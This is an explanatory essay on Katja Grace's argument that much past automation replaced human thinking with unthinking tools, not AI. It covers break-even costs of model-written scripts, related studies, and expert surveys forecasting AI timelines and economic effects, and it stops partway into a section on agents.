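# Katja Grace's "Automated intelligence is not AI": automation, intelligence and agents

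## What does the post argue?

*Automated intelligence is not AI* (2020) is a blog post of roughly 550 words by Katja Grace, who researches the future effects of artificial intelligence. Grace questions the habit of using "artificial intelligence" as a name for whatever technology ends up doing the thinking that people now do. She argues that past automation eliminated a good deal of human thinking using things nobody would call intelligent, such as toasters.

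Grace and the AI researcher Paul Christiano started AI Impacts in 2014. The project is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and studies when human-level AI might arrive and how it would affect the world. Grace is better known for the project's surveys of AI researchers, the main subject of TIME's 2024 profile *Katja Grace*. She published the post first on her personal blog, world spirit sock puppet. AI Impacts ran it on 1 November 2020, and it also appeared on LessWrong, a forum focused on reasoning and AI, where the comments contain most of the useful criticism of it.

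Grace starts from the idea that AI is "whatever technology ultimately automates human cognitive labor." Cognitive labor here means the perceiving, judging, planning and deciding involved in a task, and jobs that look manual include plenty of it. She doesn't dispute that AI does cognitive labor, but she doubts that anything that takes over cognitive labor must be AI, because the things that took it over in the past "don't seem at all cognitive".

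### Four examples from the kitchen

Somebody making toast over a fire holds the bread near the heat, looks at it again and again, recognizes how done it is and moves it accordingly. A toaster holds the bread at one distance from a predictable source of heat for a set time, and nothing in it looks at the bread. Grace allows two descriptions of this. One can say that the toaster's shape embodies a lot of intelligence, or that intelligence went into creating a tool that has none. (Some of the watching survives, in fact, at a much slower pace: the owner sees that today's slice came out black and turns the dial down for tomorrow.)

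A person cleaning an oven has to look at what is stuck to the walls, work out what the different materials are, and plan how to get some of them off. A self-cleaning oven only gets very hot, which works because food residue burns to ash at temperatures that the enamel survives, so nobody needs to tell residue from enamel. Of the four examples, this one differs most from how a human does the job. A toaster still holds bread near heat, but no part of the oven's cycle corresponds to scrubbing.

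Carving a rabbit out of chocolate takes knowledge of what rabbits look like in detail and how to carve those details with a knife. With a rabbit-shaped tin as a mold, somebody just melts the chocolate and pours it in. Grace grants that this may still involve intelligence, so the automation is partial. But the knowledge of rabbits is now all in the shape of the tin, and she thinks nobody would call the tin artificial intelligence.

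Grace's most intricate example is an orange juice dispenser. Pouring by hand means identifying the juice and the glass, judging where they are relative to each other, and watching both while moving them. The dispenser has a button that a glass can press only from a narrow range of positions. The button opens a faucet, and the juice falls on a spot that is inside the glass in all of those positions. The designer has removed the need to work out exactly where the glass is. The machine doesn't recognize glasses either, so it would also pour juice into a flowerpot of the right width.

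The toaster alone is enough to refute the claim that whatever automates cognitive labor is AI, if one accepts that the toaster automates anything. Grace also makes a looser claim about how automation has gone "in practice", and her four examples are thin support for it. She did not draw them from a systematic sample of past inventions, and all four involve food. It is easy to add to the list. One commenter on LessWrong suggests the multiplication table, which holds the results of multiplications so that nobody has to work them out again. Another suggests textbooks, which fit less well because the reader still has to do much of the thinking. But there are also plenty of cases that fit the claim badly, such as the governor on a steam engine, which measures the engine's speed and adjusts the steam much as an attendant would. The post doesn't show how much past automation resembled the toaster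 and how much resembled the governor.

### Two explanations

Grace gives two reasons why unthinking things so often replaced thought, and hedges both ("some of this is", "I think a lot of this is").

The first concerns the relative scarcity of thought and materials. Someone could make toast with almost no attention by leaving many pieces of bread at different distances from the fire and eating the one that came out well. The plan has to be thought up only once, but it uses a lot of bread. People watched their toast instead because bread was scarce and they could easily spare another minute of attention. So finding thought in a task is weak evidence that the task needs it, since thought may just have been easier to spare than the alternatives.

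Prices also determine what replaces human thought. When somebody later automates such a task, human thought will tend to give way to something "that actually is cheap at the time, such as metal." But Grace is talking about automation that arrives "before we have computers that can act very similarly to brains", so the price explanation applies only to that period. As long as only brains could think, an inventor who wanted to save on human thought had to replace it with something other than thought. Once computers can think cheaply, the cheapest substitute for a person's judgment may well be a machine's judgment. Grace does not take this step in the post, but her reasoning allows it, since it is the same argument with one price changed. The post therefore does not support a general law that automation does without thinking.

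The second explanation is about repetition. People can solve a problem with what Grace calls flexible intelligence, meaning thinking that they apply as the problem arises and can use on many others. Or they can use "an inflexible system that happens to be just what you need", meaning a device, procedure or program that was built in advance for one kind of problem and does no thinking when used. People usually start with flexible intelligence because it is useful for so many things that they already have it, while hardly anyone owns a juice dispenser before pouring juice becomes a nuisance. If the problem keeps coming back, it can be worth building or buying the tool once, which frees the thinking for something else. How often it has to come back depends on the resources each option takes, which Grace doesn't quantify.

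The two explanations can both be true. Prices help explain what replaces human thought, and repetition helps explain when replacing it is worthwhile. Repetition also explains why people would replace thinking even if it was cheap, as the first explanation says. A minute of attention costs little once but a lot ten thousand times, particularly when the person has something better to do.

The condition about brain-like computers applies only to the price explanation, which matters for how well the post has aged. The argument from repetition doesn't depend on the flexible intelligence being human. A company that pays for machine reasoning on every invoice might have the same motive to write a small fixed program instead. This example extends the post's argument, since the flexible intelligence in the post is always a person's.

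Grace does not mention agents, meaning systems that pursue goals by choosing and taking actions over many steps. She also makes no forecast and does not discuss what goals an AI might have or any dangers. Readers may read these topics into the post without noticing because it appeared on AI Impacts, which lists among its research questions whether human-level AI will tend to pursue particular goals. Grace returned to automated cognitive labor in *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys* (2026), but that essay came more than five years later, so its ideas can't be assumed to be part of this post.

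### What counts as AI, and what counts as automating

Whether Grace is right that nobody would call these devices AI depends on what the term means, and the early definitions are less decisive than one might expect. The field's name goes back to *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), in which McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues requested money for a summer workshop. The sentence that people usually quote as the Dartmouth definition comes from a slightly later document, *People Interested in the Artificial Intelligence Problem* (McCarthy, 1956). This was a mailing list that John McCarthy sent round after the workshop, and some later copies of the proposal include it at the end. "For the present purpose", McCarthy wrote, the problem was to get a machine to act in "ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving."

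This definition relies on outward behavior but doesn't specify which part of the behavior counts. If the outcome counts, the toaster is artificially intelligent, because it browns toast evenly every morning, and a person who did that over an open fire would get credit for some skill. But if what the toaster does from second to second counts, the comparison is with a person who holds a slice near the fire for two minutes without once looking at it. That person would not seem intelligent, even if the toast came out well.

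The second reading better fits the aims of the Dartmouth group, who wanted machines that could use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, one of the four proposers, wrote in his part of the document that he wanted to get away from ordinary programming, in which one gives the machine a rule for each contingency and expects it to follow the rules slavishly, with no originality or common sense. A program of that sort is a fixed tool made of software. Grace's use of the word therefore agrees with that of at least some of the field's founders, although anyone who takes McCarthy's sentence to be about results alone can disagree without misquoting it.

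Some LessWrong commenters explain the difference using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from what it is designed for, or by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. One commenter observes that knowing what a rabbit mold is for makes it easier to understand, but treating it as having purposes of its own doesn't help further. That is a decent working test for "not at all cognitive", and by that test Grace's other three devices aren't cognitive either. The commenter who brought up Dennett also thought that some actual understanding is far more efficient than built-in design for a system that must adapt to a wide range of tasks, and so expected any AI powerful enough to transform the world to have some flexible intelligence. Grace's argument is consistent with that, because a fixed tool is useful only where the same kind of problem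 recurs.

One commenter on *Automated intelligence is not AI* objects more directly to the verb "automate". A toaster, this commenter writes, may eliminate the need for cognitive labor, or replace it with a process that involves no thinking, but it does not *automate* that labor. To do that, a machine would need information about the bread and the fire, and would have to use it to decide where to hold the bread, when to turn it and when to stop. According to the thread, "obviated" is a better word for what happens to most cognitive labor, typically because somebody engineers the surroundings so that the labor is no longer necessary.

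This objection doesn't change the facts. Everyone in the discussion agrees that no person watches the bread any more and that no machine does either. Grace moves from "automates" in her first sentence to "replaced" in her third, apparently without intending a distinction. The objection saves the claim that whatever automates cognitive labor is AI by narrowing it. If automating cognitive labor means having a machine do the perceiving and deciding, toasters and molds are no longer counterexamples.

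The narrow equation also fails, because a pocket calculator carries out the steps of an arithmetic problem, work that clerks were once paid to do, yet few people call it AI. This example is not Grace's. The broad sense is still worth keeping in view, because a person whose job was to watch the bread is affected in the same way whether the new machine thinks or makes thinking unnecessary. That difference matters a great deal, though, to somebody trying to work out what sort of thing the machine is. The original equation encourages people to decide what the machine is by looking at whether it replaces a person's mental work. This is roughly Grace's complaint, so the objection is best read as a clearer wording of her point.

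Another commenter argued that the cognitive labor was done by whoever designed the rabbit mold, and that everything afterwards saves people from repeating that labor and reduces the number who need to know what the designer knew. Grace agreed, writing "that's the kind of thing I had in mind in the last paragraph", which is about repetition. On this account, a fixed tool, much like the multiplication table, lets people reuse thinking that was done once.

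Grace answered only the first half of that comment, and the second half is more interesting. The commenter imagines asking a machine for a chocolate rabbit mold and getting one with no further human help. In the commenter's view, the machine would be narrow AI if it only searched advertisements for the right words, more general if it designed the mold from earlier examples of rabbit molds and chocolate molds, and very general if it began by reading about chocolatiers, Easter and materials science. The post does not cover this case. A tin still replaces the carver, as Grace says, but almost anyone would call the machine that replaces the tin's designer AI.

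## When is a fixed tool better than thinking each time?

Simple arithmetic, which is not in Grace's post, shows how often a problem has to recur before a fixed tool is worth building. Say that thinking about a case costs *h*, that a fixed tool costs *F* to build, and that each use of the tool costs *m*. Then *n* cases cost *nh* with thinking and *F* + *nm* with the tool, so the tool is cheaper once

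*n* > *F* / (*h* − *m*)

provided that *h* is greater than *m*. The right-hand side is the break-even number. If using the tool costs as much as thinking, no amount of repetition will pay for it.

Consider a company that gets invoices in one standard layout and wants the supplier, date and total from each. Here are some invented prices, with a script that always costs $0.001 to run:

| Cost of reading one invoice | Cost of writing the script | Break-even number |
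|---|---|---|
| Person, $1 | Programmer, $500 | about 500 |
| Model, $0.02 | Programmer, $500 | about 26,000 |
| Model, $0.02 | Model, $5 | about 260 |
| Cheaper model, $0.002 | Cheaper model, $0.50 | 500 |

A company that pays a clerk to read 2,000 invoices a year could have a programmer write a script to do it instead, and would recover the programmer's fee in three months. If a model were already reading the invoices for two cents each, recovering the fee would take thirteen years, and nobody would commission the script. But a model that can read an invoice can often write the script too, and if that costs $5, the script pays for itself in under two months.

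Cheaper machine intelligence reduces how much a tool can save on thinking, but it also makes tools cheaper to build. The net effect depends on whether the price of thinking or the price of building tools falls faster. In the last row both have fallen by nine tenths, yet the break-even number has risen because the script's running cost hasn't changed. If having the model read an invoice ever became as cheap as running the script, the script would be pointless, though this is hard to imagine when the model is itself an enormous program.

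The savings are also smaller. On 1,000 invoices, the programmer's script saves $499 compared with the clerk, while the model's script saves $14 compared with using the model directly. A company could reasonably ignore $14, so at these prices the choice may depend more on errors than on cost.

### Making the cases alike

The formula treats the number of cases as given, but people can often increase it. For example, a company that persuades forty suppliers to use one form turns forty small batches of invoices into one large batch.

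The MIT economist David Autor calls this environmental control in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), which asks why two centuries of automation have left most people employed. Part of the answer is what Autor calls Polanyi's paradox, that "we know more than we can tell". People do many things by rules they can't state, so nobody can write those rules into a program. Engineers can get round this by making the surroundings regular enough for an inflexible machine to work, or by using machine learning, in which a machine infers the unstated rules from many examples.

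Autor's clearest example of environmental control is windshield installation. Robots install windshields in car factories, where every car arrives in the same position with a clean, empty frame. Companies that replace broken windshields send technicians, because removing the old glass and preparing the frame takes more adaptability than any robot could offer at a sensible price in 2015. Amazon's warehouses fell between these two cases. Robots from Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, carried whole shelves across a level floor to human workers. A laser pointer showed the workers which item to take, but they still had to pick it out by hand because the merchandise, unlike the floor, couldn't be made uniform.

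Making an environment regular can be worthwhile even when the up-front cost is very large. Autor points out that ordinary cars work only because people have levelled and paved so much ground, and that roads, parking lots and similar surfaces in the lower 48 American states cover an area about the size of Ohio. This much paving is justified only because people make an enormous number of journeys.

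Autor puts the driverless car in the same group, calling it "somewhat akin to a train running on invisible tracks." Google's car navigated mainly by comparing its sensor data with maps on which people had marked every road, signal and fixed obstacle. It could brake for a pedestrian, but its human operator had to take over if it met an unexpected detour, or a crossing guard instead of a traffic light.

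About half of that description still fits in 2026. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, has carried paying passengers for several years without a person in the driver's seat to take over where the tracks end. It has usually mapped a city in detail before opening a service there, which is the sort of environmental control Autor had in mind. But the car also has to deal with the crossing guard, and a map can't help with that. For that it relies on machine learning and, if necessary, advice from remote staff. It is hard to judge from outside how much of the driving now depends on mapping and how much on machine learning.

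Autor explains machine learning with chairs. A programmer who defines a chair as having legs, a seat and a back will miss stools, but dropping the back from the definition will let in small tables. A learning system instead works from many labelled pictures and can then recognize chairs that were not in them. Autor found such systems "typically only so-so" in 2015, a judgment that is now badly out of date. They also don't fit neatly into either of Grace's two options. A chair recognizer is like a fixed tool because somebody builds it in advance for one problem, but it can recognize chairs that nobody anticipated. A language model that can read an invoice, a lease or a complaint is much closer to flexible intelligence, though it also took a large upfront investment. It seems better to treat Grace's two options as the ends of a range.

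The philosopher Luciano Floridi reached much the same view as Autor. In industrial robotics, an envelope is the space within which a robot can work. Floridi (2019), in *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, extends the word to any surroundings that people shape around a machine's limited abilities. A dishwasher, for example, is a waterproof box in which spraying hot water is enough to clean the dishes, so nobody has to build an android to wash them at the sink. Floridi expected driverless vehicles to do well first in places like airports, where the surroundings are easy to control. He thought the school bus in his village, where there is snow and no phone signal, was very unlikely to become driverless.

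Floridi distinguishes difficult tasks, which need skill, like tying shoelaces, from complex tasks, which need many computational steps, like playing good chess. Machines handle complex tasks well and difficult ones badly, so the way to automate a difficult task is to change the surroundings until the task becomes a complex one instead. Floridi's example is ironing. A Spanish university had built TEO, a humanoid robot that could iron a shirt if somebody laid it on the board, but Floridi expected that ironing would eventually be done by boxes that take in wrinkled clothes and return ironed ones.

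Floridi and Grace would agree on the facts about dishwashers but differ over what to call "AI". For Floridi, AI succeeds by detaching success at a task from any need for intelligence, and a chess app on a phone is a good example. Grace doesn't want to use the name for at least some things that succeed without thought. Floridi adds to Grace's post an explanation of how the detachment happens, which usually involves changing the task's surroundings as well as inventing a device.

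### When a model writes the tool

The LessWrong commenter imagined asking a machine for a chocolate rabbit mold, and models now routinely do something similar with software. The model does the thinking and writes a program, which then runs without the model. This is much more than searching advertisements, which was the simplest version the commenter described.

*TabClean* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes a program to clean tables. In a table of flights, for example, the same time may appear as 730, 7:30 or 07:30 AM. A model could correct every cell, but it would have to do so again for next week's table. In TabClean, people correct a small sample of rows, and the model identifies common errors from the sample and writes a Python program to fix them, with conditions that stop each repair from changing ambiguous values. The system runs the program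 on the sample, sends the mistakes back to the model for another attempt, and keeps the best version. That program then cleans the full table, and later tables with the same columns, without a model. On five of six standard benchmarks, TabClean did better than the earlier methods tested, some of which used a model to make the repairs.

Several groups have measured how many times a fixed tool must be used before it saves tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies charge. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies the break-even formula above to tasks where a request has to become a correctly formed software command. Writing the code took 9,600 tokens and having a model handle one request took 552, so the code saved tokens after about 17 requests. In *SCRIBES* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), models extracted facts from websites, either page by page or by writing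 one script for all similar pages on a site. To write a script, the model needs a page's full code, which is about 3.7 times as long as its plain text, so scripts save tokens from about four similar pages. In a larger run, the scripts covered 113,129 pages with 4,661 calls to the model.

*Agentic Compilation* (Chundru, 2026) reports the widest cost gap. Repeating a web task 500 times costs about $150 if a model guides every step, but less than $0.10 if a model writes a plan once. Chundru works for a company in this business and calculated the $150 from assumed page sizes, without running the task that way. The same calculation gives about $15 if the system reuses most of what it has already read.

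These break-even numbers are far below the 260 in the invoice example. They are probably too low, because they include the cost of the model but leave out most of the human work, and an hour of that work costs more than a great many tokens. Someone has to describe the workflow precisely for Trooskens and colleagues' system and correct the sample rows for Wang and colleagues', and Chundru has a person review each plan before it runs.

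Li (2026), in *PreAct*, measures time instead. Li's system operates phone apps, desktop programs and websites through the screen, and saves a successful run as a program it can replay. Replays on the web were 8.5 to 13 times faster than working the task out again. Preparing and checking a program took 162% of the original run's time on the phone and 217% on the desktop. Li writes that the first replay makes up for this preparation, but that can't be right for time, because a replay can't save more than one full run. Recovering the time takes at least two repeats on the phone and three on the desktop, which is still very few.

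The most useful comparison of accuracy is in *FlashScript* (Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2026), which used 120 office requests, made from 12 templates with ten variants each. One request was to plot a website's engaged users if the figure had dropped by more than 10% since a certain date. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, did every request three times, working out the steps afresh each time, and got 89% right. A stronger Anthropic model then wrote one program per template, using the template and a successful run. The programs were right every time, using about one-seventieth of the input tokens per run and a third of the running time. They were also right on all 108 variants that weren't used to write them, compared with 90% for Haiku alone.

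The stronger model wrote the programs but didn't do the work they were compared with, which may explain some of that advantage. However, it also wrote instructions for Haiku, which reached 97% with them. Some of the remaining errors were slips that a program doesn't make, like adding up a column of daily visits wrongly. The difference grew when Sabouri and colleagues combined up to ten requests in one prompt. Haiku with instructions fell to about 23%, mixing up the instructions and drawing plots nobody had asked for, while the programs still got everything right.

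Fixed tools also appeal because they are predictable. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) reports that four setups in which a model reasoned through each task gave different results from before on 38% to 74% of repeated tasks. Someone responsible for the result may prefer a program they can check once, even if it saves no money.

### Varied, changing and rare cases

Fixed programs suit Sabouri and colleagues' requests very well, because the requests are a dozen tasks repeated with different dates and thresholds. They suit real invoices less well. Trooskens and colleagues also tested 5,680 invoices, often badly scanned and in the formats of hundreds of suppliers. Fixed text patterns got 20.3% of the key fields right, and a model reading each invoice got 80.0%. (The paper's text gives the gap as 80 points, but its table shows about 60.) The patterns took less than a millisecond per invoice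 and the model about six seconds, but that speed is of little use when four fields in five are wrong. The patterns did worst on customer names and amounts of money, getting around 10% right.

Whether a fixed tool is good enough depends on how regular the individual field is. In *From Chaos to Automation* (2025), flexible text patterns did about as well as language models on email addresses and phone numbers, which look similar everywhere. The patterns had trouble with invoices that labelled several amounts as the total, where a person would pick the right one from context. *Scout* (2026) notes the same weakness in an earlier system that had a model write extraction programs. That system failed when the answer wasn't stated in the text and had to be inferred.

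Even when pages are similar, a script can do worse than reading each one. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the same model scored 40.4 out of 100 when it read every page and 34.3 when it wrote a script. More than half of that loss occurs on the page the model used to write the script, where the score was 36.6, so variation between pages explains only part of it. The rest presumably comes from the difficulty of writing rules for what the model can read off the page, which is Polanyi's paradox again, with a machine in place of the person.

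A tool can also have faults from the start that are easy to miss. One of Li's stored programs filled in a phone's new-contact form, pressed Save and reported success without creating a contact. Li therefore reran each new program from a clean start and kept it only if an independent check confirmed the result. With the check, the system solved on average 1.2 more of 15 phone tasks the second time, but without the check it solved 1.4 fewer because it kept reusing programs that didn't work.

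Change causes similar trouble. Many of Li's web tasks were questions about an online shop, such as which product had sold best in a given year, and the check rejected about 83% of the programs because they relied on values that had since changed on the page. Chundru's plans store where to look on a page rather than what was there. Chundru argues that they rarely need rewriting because major redesigns come only every year or so. That is plausible for many business websites, but Chundru offers no long-term data. By the formula, a tool has to recover its cost before the next change, so even the $5 script would never do so if the invoice layout changed every 100 invoices.

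Rare tasks are an obvious problem for fixed tools, and a bigger one for a system that has to do many different things, because each kind of task needs its own tool, which takes work to build. The formula helps explain why the LessWrong commenter who brought up Dennett favored understanding for such a system. A system that does 10,000 kinds of task three times each might not reach the break-even number for any of them, despite doing 30,000 tasks in total. Making programs easier to write lowers that number, but someone or something must still notice that a task is recurring and tell which of its details will vary, and a single case doesn't show this. When Sabouri and colleagues had the model write programs from one successful run without the template, the programs worked on that request but failed on some of the others.

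Many of the better systems combine fixed programs with calls to a model. Sabouri and colleagues' programs still call a model 1.5 times per run on average, for instance to phrase the reply. On the varied invoices, Trooskens and colleagues also tried a program that fixed the order of the steps and called a model to read the fields. It matched the model's 80.0% on key fields, did better on the individual lines of each invoice (80.4% against 74.5%), and typically took less than half the time. When the screen is one that Li's program wasn't written for, the program stops and the model takes over from there.

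## Does the distinction change forecasts of AI?

Grace makes no forecast in the post, so readers must infer its implications for forecasting. If a toaster can take over work that used to need thought, machines may be able to do a job long before AI can. Someone who confuses the dates of these two developments can make at least three mistakes.

### Three mistakes

Forecasts of AI can go wrong if they treat all past automation as AI progress. For example, a forecaster might plot the hours of housework that machines have taken over since 1900 and extend the line to guess when machines will think as well as people. That line would mostly reflect dishwashers, washing machines and self-cleaning ovens, and it might look much the same if nobody had invented the computer. The same confusion can make people too relaxed about AI. Most people still have jobs after two centuries of automation, but if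 most of the machines involved did no thinking, that history is weak evidence about machines that think.

Fixed tools are evidence about AI when an AI built them. A script that a model wrote to clean tables doesn't think, but getting it written so cheaply required a capable model. So a forecaster tracking AI progress should also look at whether a person or an AI designed the tools. Until recently, it was nearly always a person.

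Forecasters can also assume that a task must wait for thinking machines when a fixed tool could do it sooner. In 1990, someone watching shop assistants talk with customers, guess what they wanted and persuade them to buy it might have concluded that machines couldn't sell much until they could talk. Online shops then took over a good deal of selling with photographs, a search box and a button. Some of the thinking moved to the customer, so this automation was partial, as with the chocolate rabbit. Still, a forecast that tied automated selling to talking machines would have been decades late. A suitable tool may not exist for every task, though, and forecasters can't assume that somebody will find one.

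The third mistake is to infer broad intelligence from success at one task. A chess program can beat every human player and be unable to do anything else, although a person who played that well would probably be good at some other things too. This mistake is less serious with language models than with chess programs. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged models' output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from American occupations, in over 60,000 evaluations. If AI advanced by sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks, success at one task would be weak evidence of success at the rest, but Mertens and colleagues found little sign of such jumps. Success on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025, and the improvement was broad.

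A language model could attempt all of those tasks, so the result doesn't extend to folding laundry. The kind of system that did the task also matters, since Sabouri and colleagues' error-free office programs couldn't handle any request outside their dozen templates.

### Two questions with very different answers

Grace's surveys of AI researchers show how much a forecast can depend on a definition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports answers that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. One question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another was about full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when every occupation is "fully automatable", meaning that people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply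 than human workers.

Both definitions are based on results, so a vast collection of toasters, molds and scripts would qualify if it covered everything, as would a single machine that thinks. Participants were also told to consider what was feasible, whether or not anybody would adopt it, and to ignore advantages that come simply from being human, as in jury service.

In 2023, 1,714 participants answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. These are the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in each of three surveys:

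| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap is strange because occupations are made of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job, or very nearly. Different participants got the two questions, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary on LessWrong, so nobody had to contradict themselves to produce the gap. But together the answers imply that machines will be better than people at every task for about seventy years before they can do every occupation. In *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wondered whether researchers really expected the world to "effectively sit on that for several generations".

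Grace and colleagues write, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts," but they suggest several possible causes. If the two definitions refer to the same event, the gap looks like a framing effect, in which the wording or presentation of a question changes people's answers. Participants may also see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions make them. Only the HLMI question told participants to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the FAOL question, the participants who received it had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

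The last of these causes seems the most promising. Someone who has just named one of the hardest occupations to automate, and estimated when it will be automated, can hardly give an earlier date for all occupations. Nothing prompted the HLMI group to think about the hardest task. But the surveys didn't vary these features separately, so this is only a guess.

Measuring the disagreement in years also makes it look bigger than it is. The 2023 forecasts reached a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037, only ten years apart. The FAOL forecast then took 79 years to climb to 50%, rising about half a percentage point a year, so a modest difference in probability becomes a difference of decades. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that drawing such a curve requires judgment both in fitting a distribution to each person's answers and in combining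 the distributions.

These results don't clearly support Grace's post. Participants may have imagined narrow tools automating individual tasks and thought that a whole occupation needed a flexible mind to coordinate its tasks, but the HLMI and FAOL questions didn't specify how the machines would work. Changes to the questions unrelated to the post's distinction also changed the forecast dates substantially. Participants asked for the year by which HLMI would have a given probability reached an even chance in 17 years, while those asked for the probability by a given year reached it in 34. To test the distinction, researchers would have to ask one group when machines of any kind could do every task, and another when a single flexible system could.

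Still, anyone who quotes one of these dates needs to say which question it answers. *2022 AI expert survey results*, the announcement of the 2022 survey, led with the HLMI date and acknowledged "biasedly not including" the answers about FAOL. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, presents the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates as a framing effect, but describes HLMI as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. It sets a much easier standard than the one Grace's participants were given, and a long gap between that standard and FAOL would need little explanation.

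### Newer forecasts

The dates 2047 and 2116 reflect what researchers thought in the autumn of 2023. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, and the results are now out. AI Impacts' *FAQ* advised in October 2025 that all such forecasts be treated as rough estimates, and one from the new survey has already proved much too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, points out that the median researcher in December 2024 expected AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the prize problems, found by AI.

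The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports more recent forecasts, from a panel surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of the human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of prediction) in 2047. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen, the experts reach even odds only around the late 2050s.

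That is later than the 2023 date for HLMI, even though this AGI would be much easier to build, since it doesn't have to do physical work, cost less than people or manage the last tenth of the tasks. The two forecasts come from different people answering different questions, and a panel can take years to agree that something exists, so the later date doesn't necessarily mean that experts have become more pessimistic.

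Forecasts that use the label HLMI don't always define it the same way either. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses it for AI that is better than people at every *cognitive* task, and reports a median forecast of 2030 from an earlier round of forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes that group, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals who worry about the consequences. The date may be early because the definition leaves out physical work, because of who answered, or both.

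The AI Futures Project's staff expect things to happen even faster. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote on 10 November that AI will probably be able to replace a leading company's human AI researchers in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their biggest reason was an estimate by METR, an AI evaluation group, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. The AI Futures Project is a small group with unusually early forecasts, and its dates depend heavily on how much AI now speeds up AI research. But the panel answered about half a year before METR's estimate, which is a long time given how fast AI is changing in 2026.

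### Capability and economic effect

A forecast of what AI can do is also different from a forecast of its effect on the economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave a 47% chance that AI would have made moderate progress by 2030, with systems that complete five-day coding tasks and run partly autonomous laboratories, and a 14% chance that progress would be rapid. The AI experts gave the two outcomes a combined 62% chance, almost the same as the economists' 61%.

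Yet the economists expected growth to stay close to its historical trend, at about 2.5% a year up to 2050. When told to assume rapid progress, they raised this only to 3.5%. That scenario includes AI that runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive, and robots that do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. The median economist still expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62.6% in 2025, and attributed only about half of the fall to AI. They were very unsure about growth, with 80% ranges running from 1% to 7%.

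They mostly cited delays and bottlenecks. Power plants and data centers take years to build, some sectors will keep depending on human labor, and electricity and the personal computer were in wide use for decades before productivity rose much. Some of that delay probably comes from what Autor calls environmental control, since a business has to reorganize around a new machine before it benefits much.

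So far, the economists' forecast of fast AI progress and a fairly normal economy has held up. Todd found in October 2026 that most forecasters had underestimated AI's progress over the previous 18 months, but had been right not to expect large effects on growth or employment yet. This is weak evidence about 2050, and 3.5% seems low for a world with those robots. Grace's examples show that the reverse can also happen, since better molds and ovens can save a great deal of labor without any progress in AI.

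### When the target is every task

A good reply to most of this is that the distinction stops mattering once the target is every task. HLMI includes rare tasks that never reach the break-even number, and new tasks that nobody has built a tool for because nobody foresaw them. It also includes inventing tools and noticing when one no longer works, since people do those jobs too. In a world with only fixed tools, the toolmakers would still have work. Machines could do everything only once some of them could do the toolmakers' thinking, so full automation and flexible AI might arrive at nearly the same time.

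Half of this seems right. It is very hard to see how machines could do every task without flexible intelligence somewhere among them. The word "unaided" in the HLMI definition makes it harder still, because someone has to decide when to use a machine like a toaster.

But the distinction matters for forecasts about *most* tasks. Someone whose job consists mainly of common tasks could lose it to fixed tools long before any machine can do the rare ones, so a forecast of HLMI is a poor guide to when they will lose it.

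Flexible AI could also arrive well before full automation, because automating "every task" includes automating physical work. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected wiring a house to be among the last of 39 tasks that AI would manage, along with solving a Millennium Prize problem. Electricians still wire houses, but OpenAI has since published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

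## Does automating thought mean building agents?

Grace's 2020 post is about whether a machine thinks when somebody uses it. Much of the argument about advanced AI is instead about whether the machine pursues goals. A machine can do either without the other. A thermostat pushes a room toward a set temperature without doing anything much like thinking. A chess program that lists good moves for a commentator does a great deal of calculation but isn't trying to win. People easily merge the two questions because every human who thinks also wants things.

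### One job done three ways

A company could pay its invoices with a fixed tool, such as a script that finds the supplier and total in their usual places, checks the total against the purchase order and sends the money if the two match. The script does no thinking, and it stops working if the supplier moves the total elsewhere on the page.

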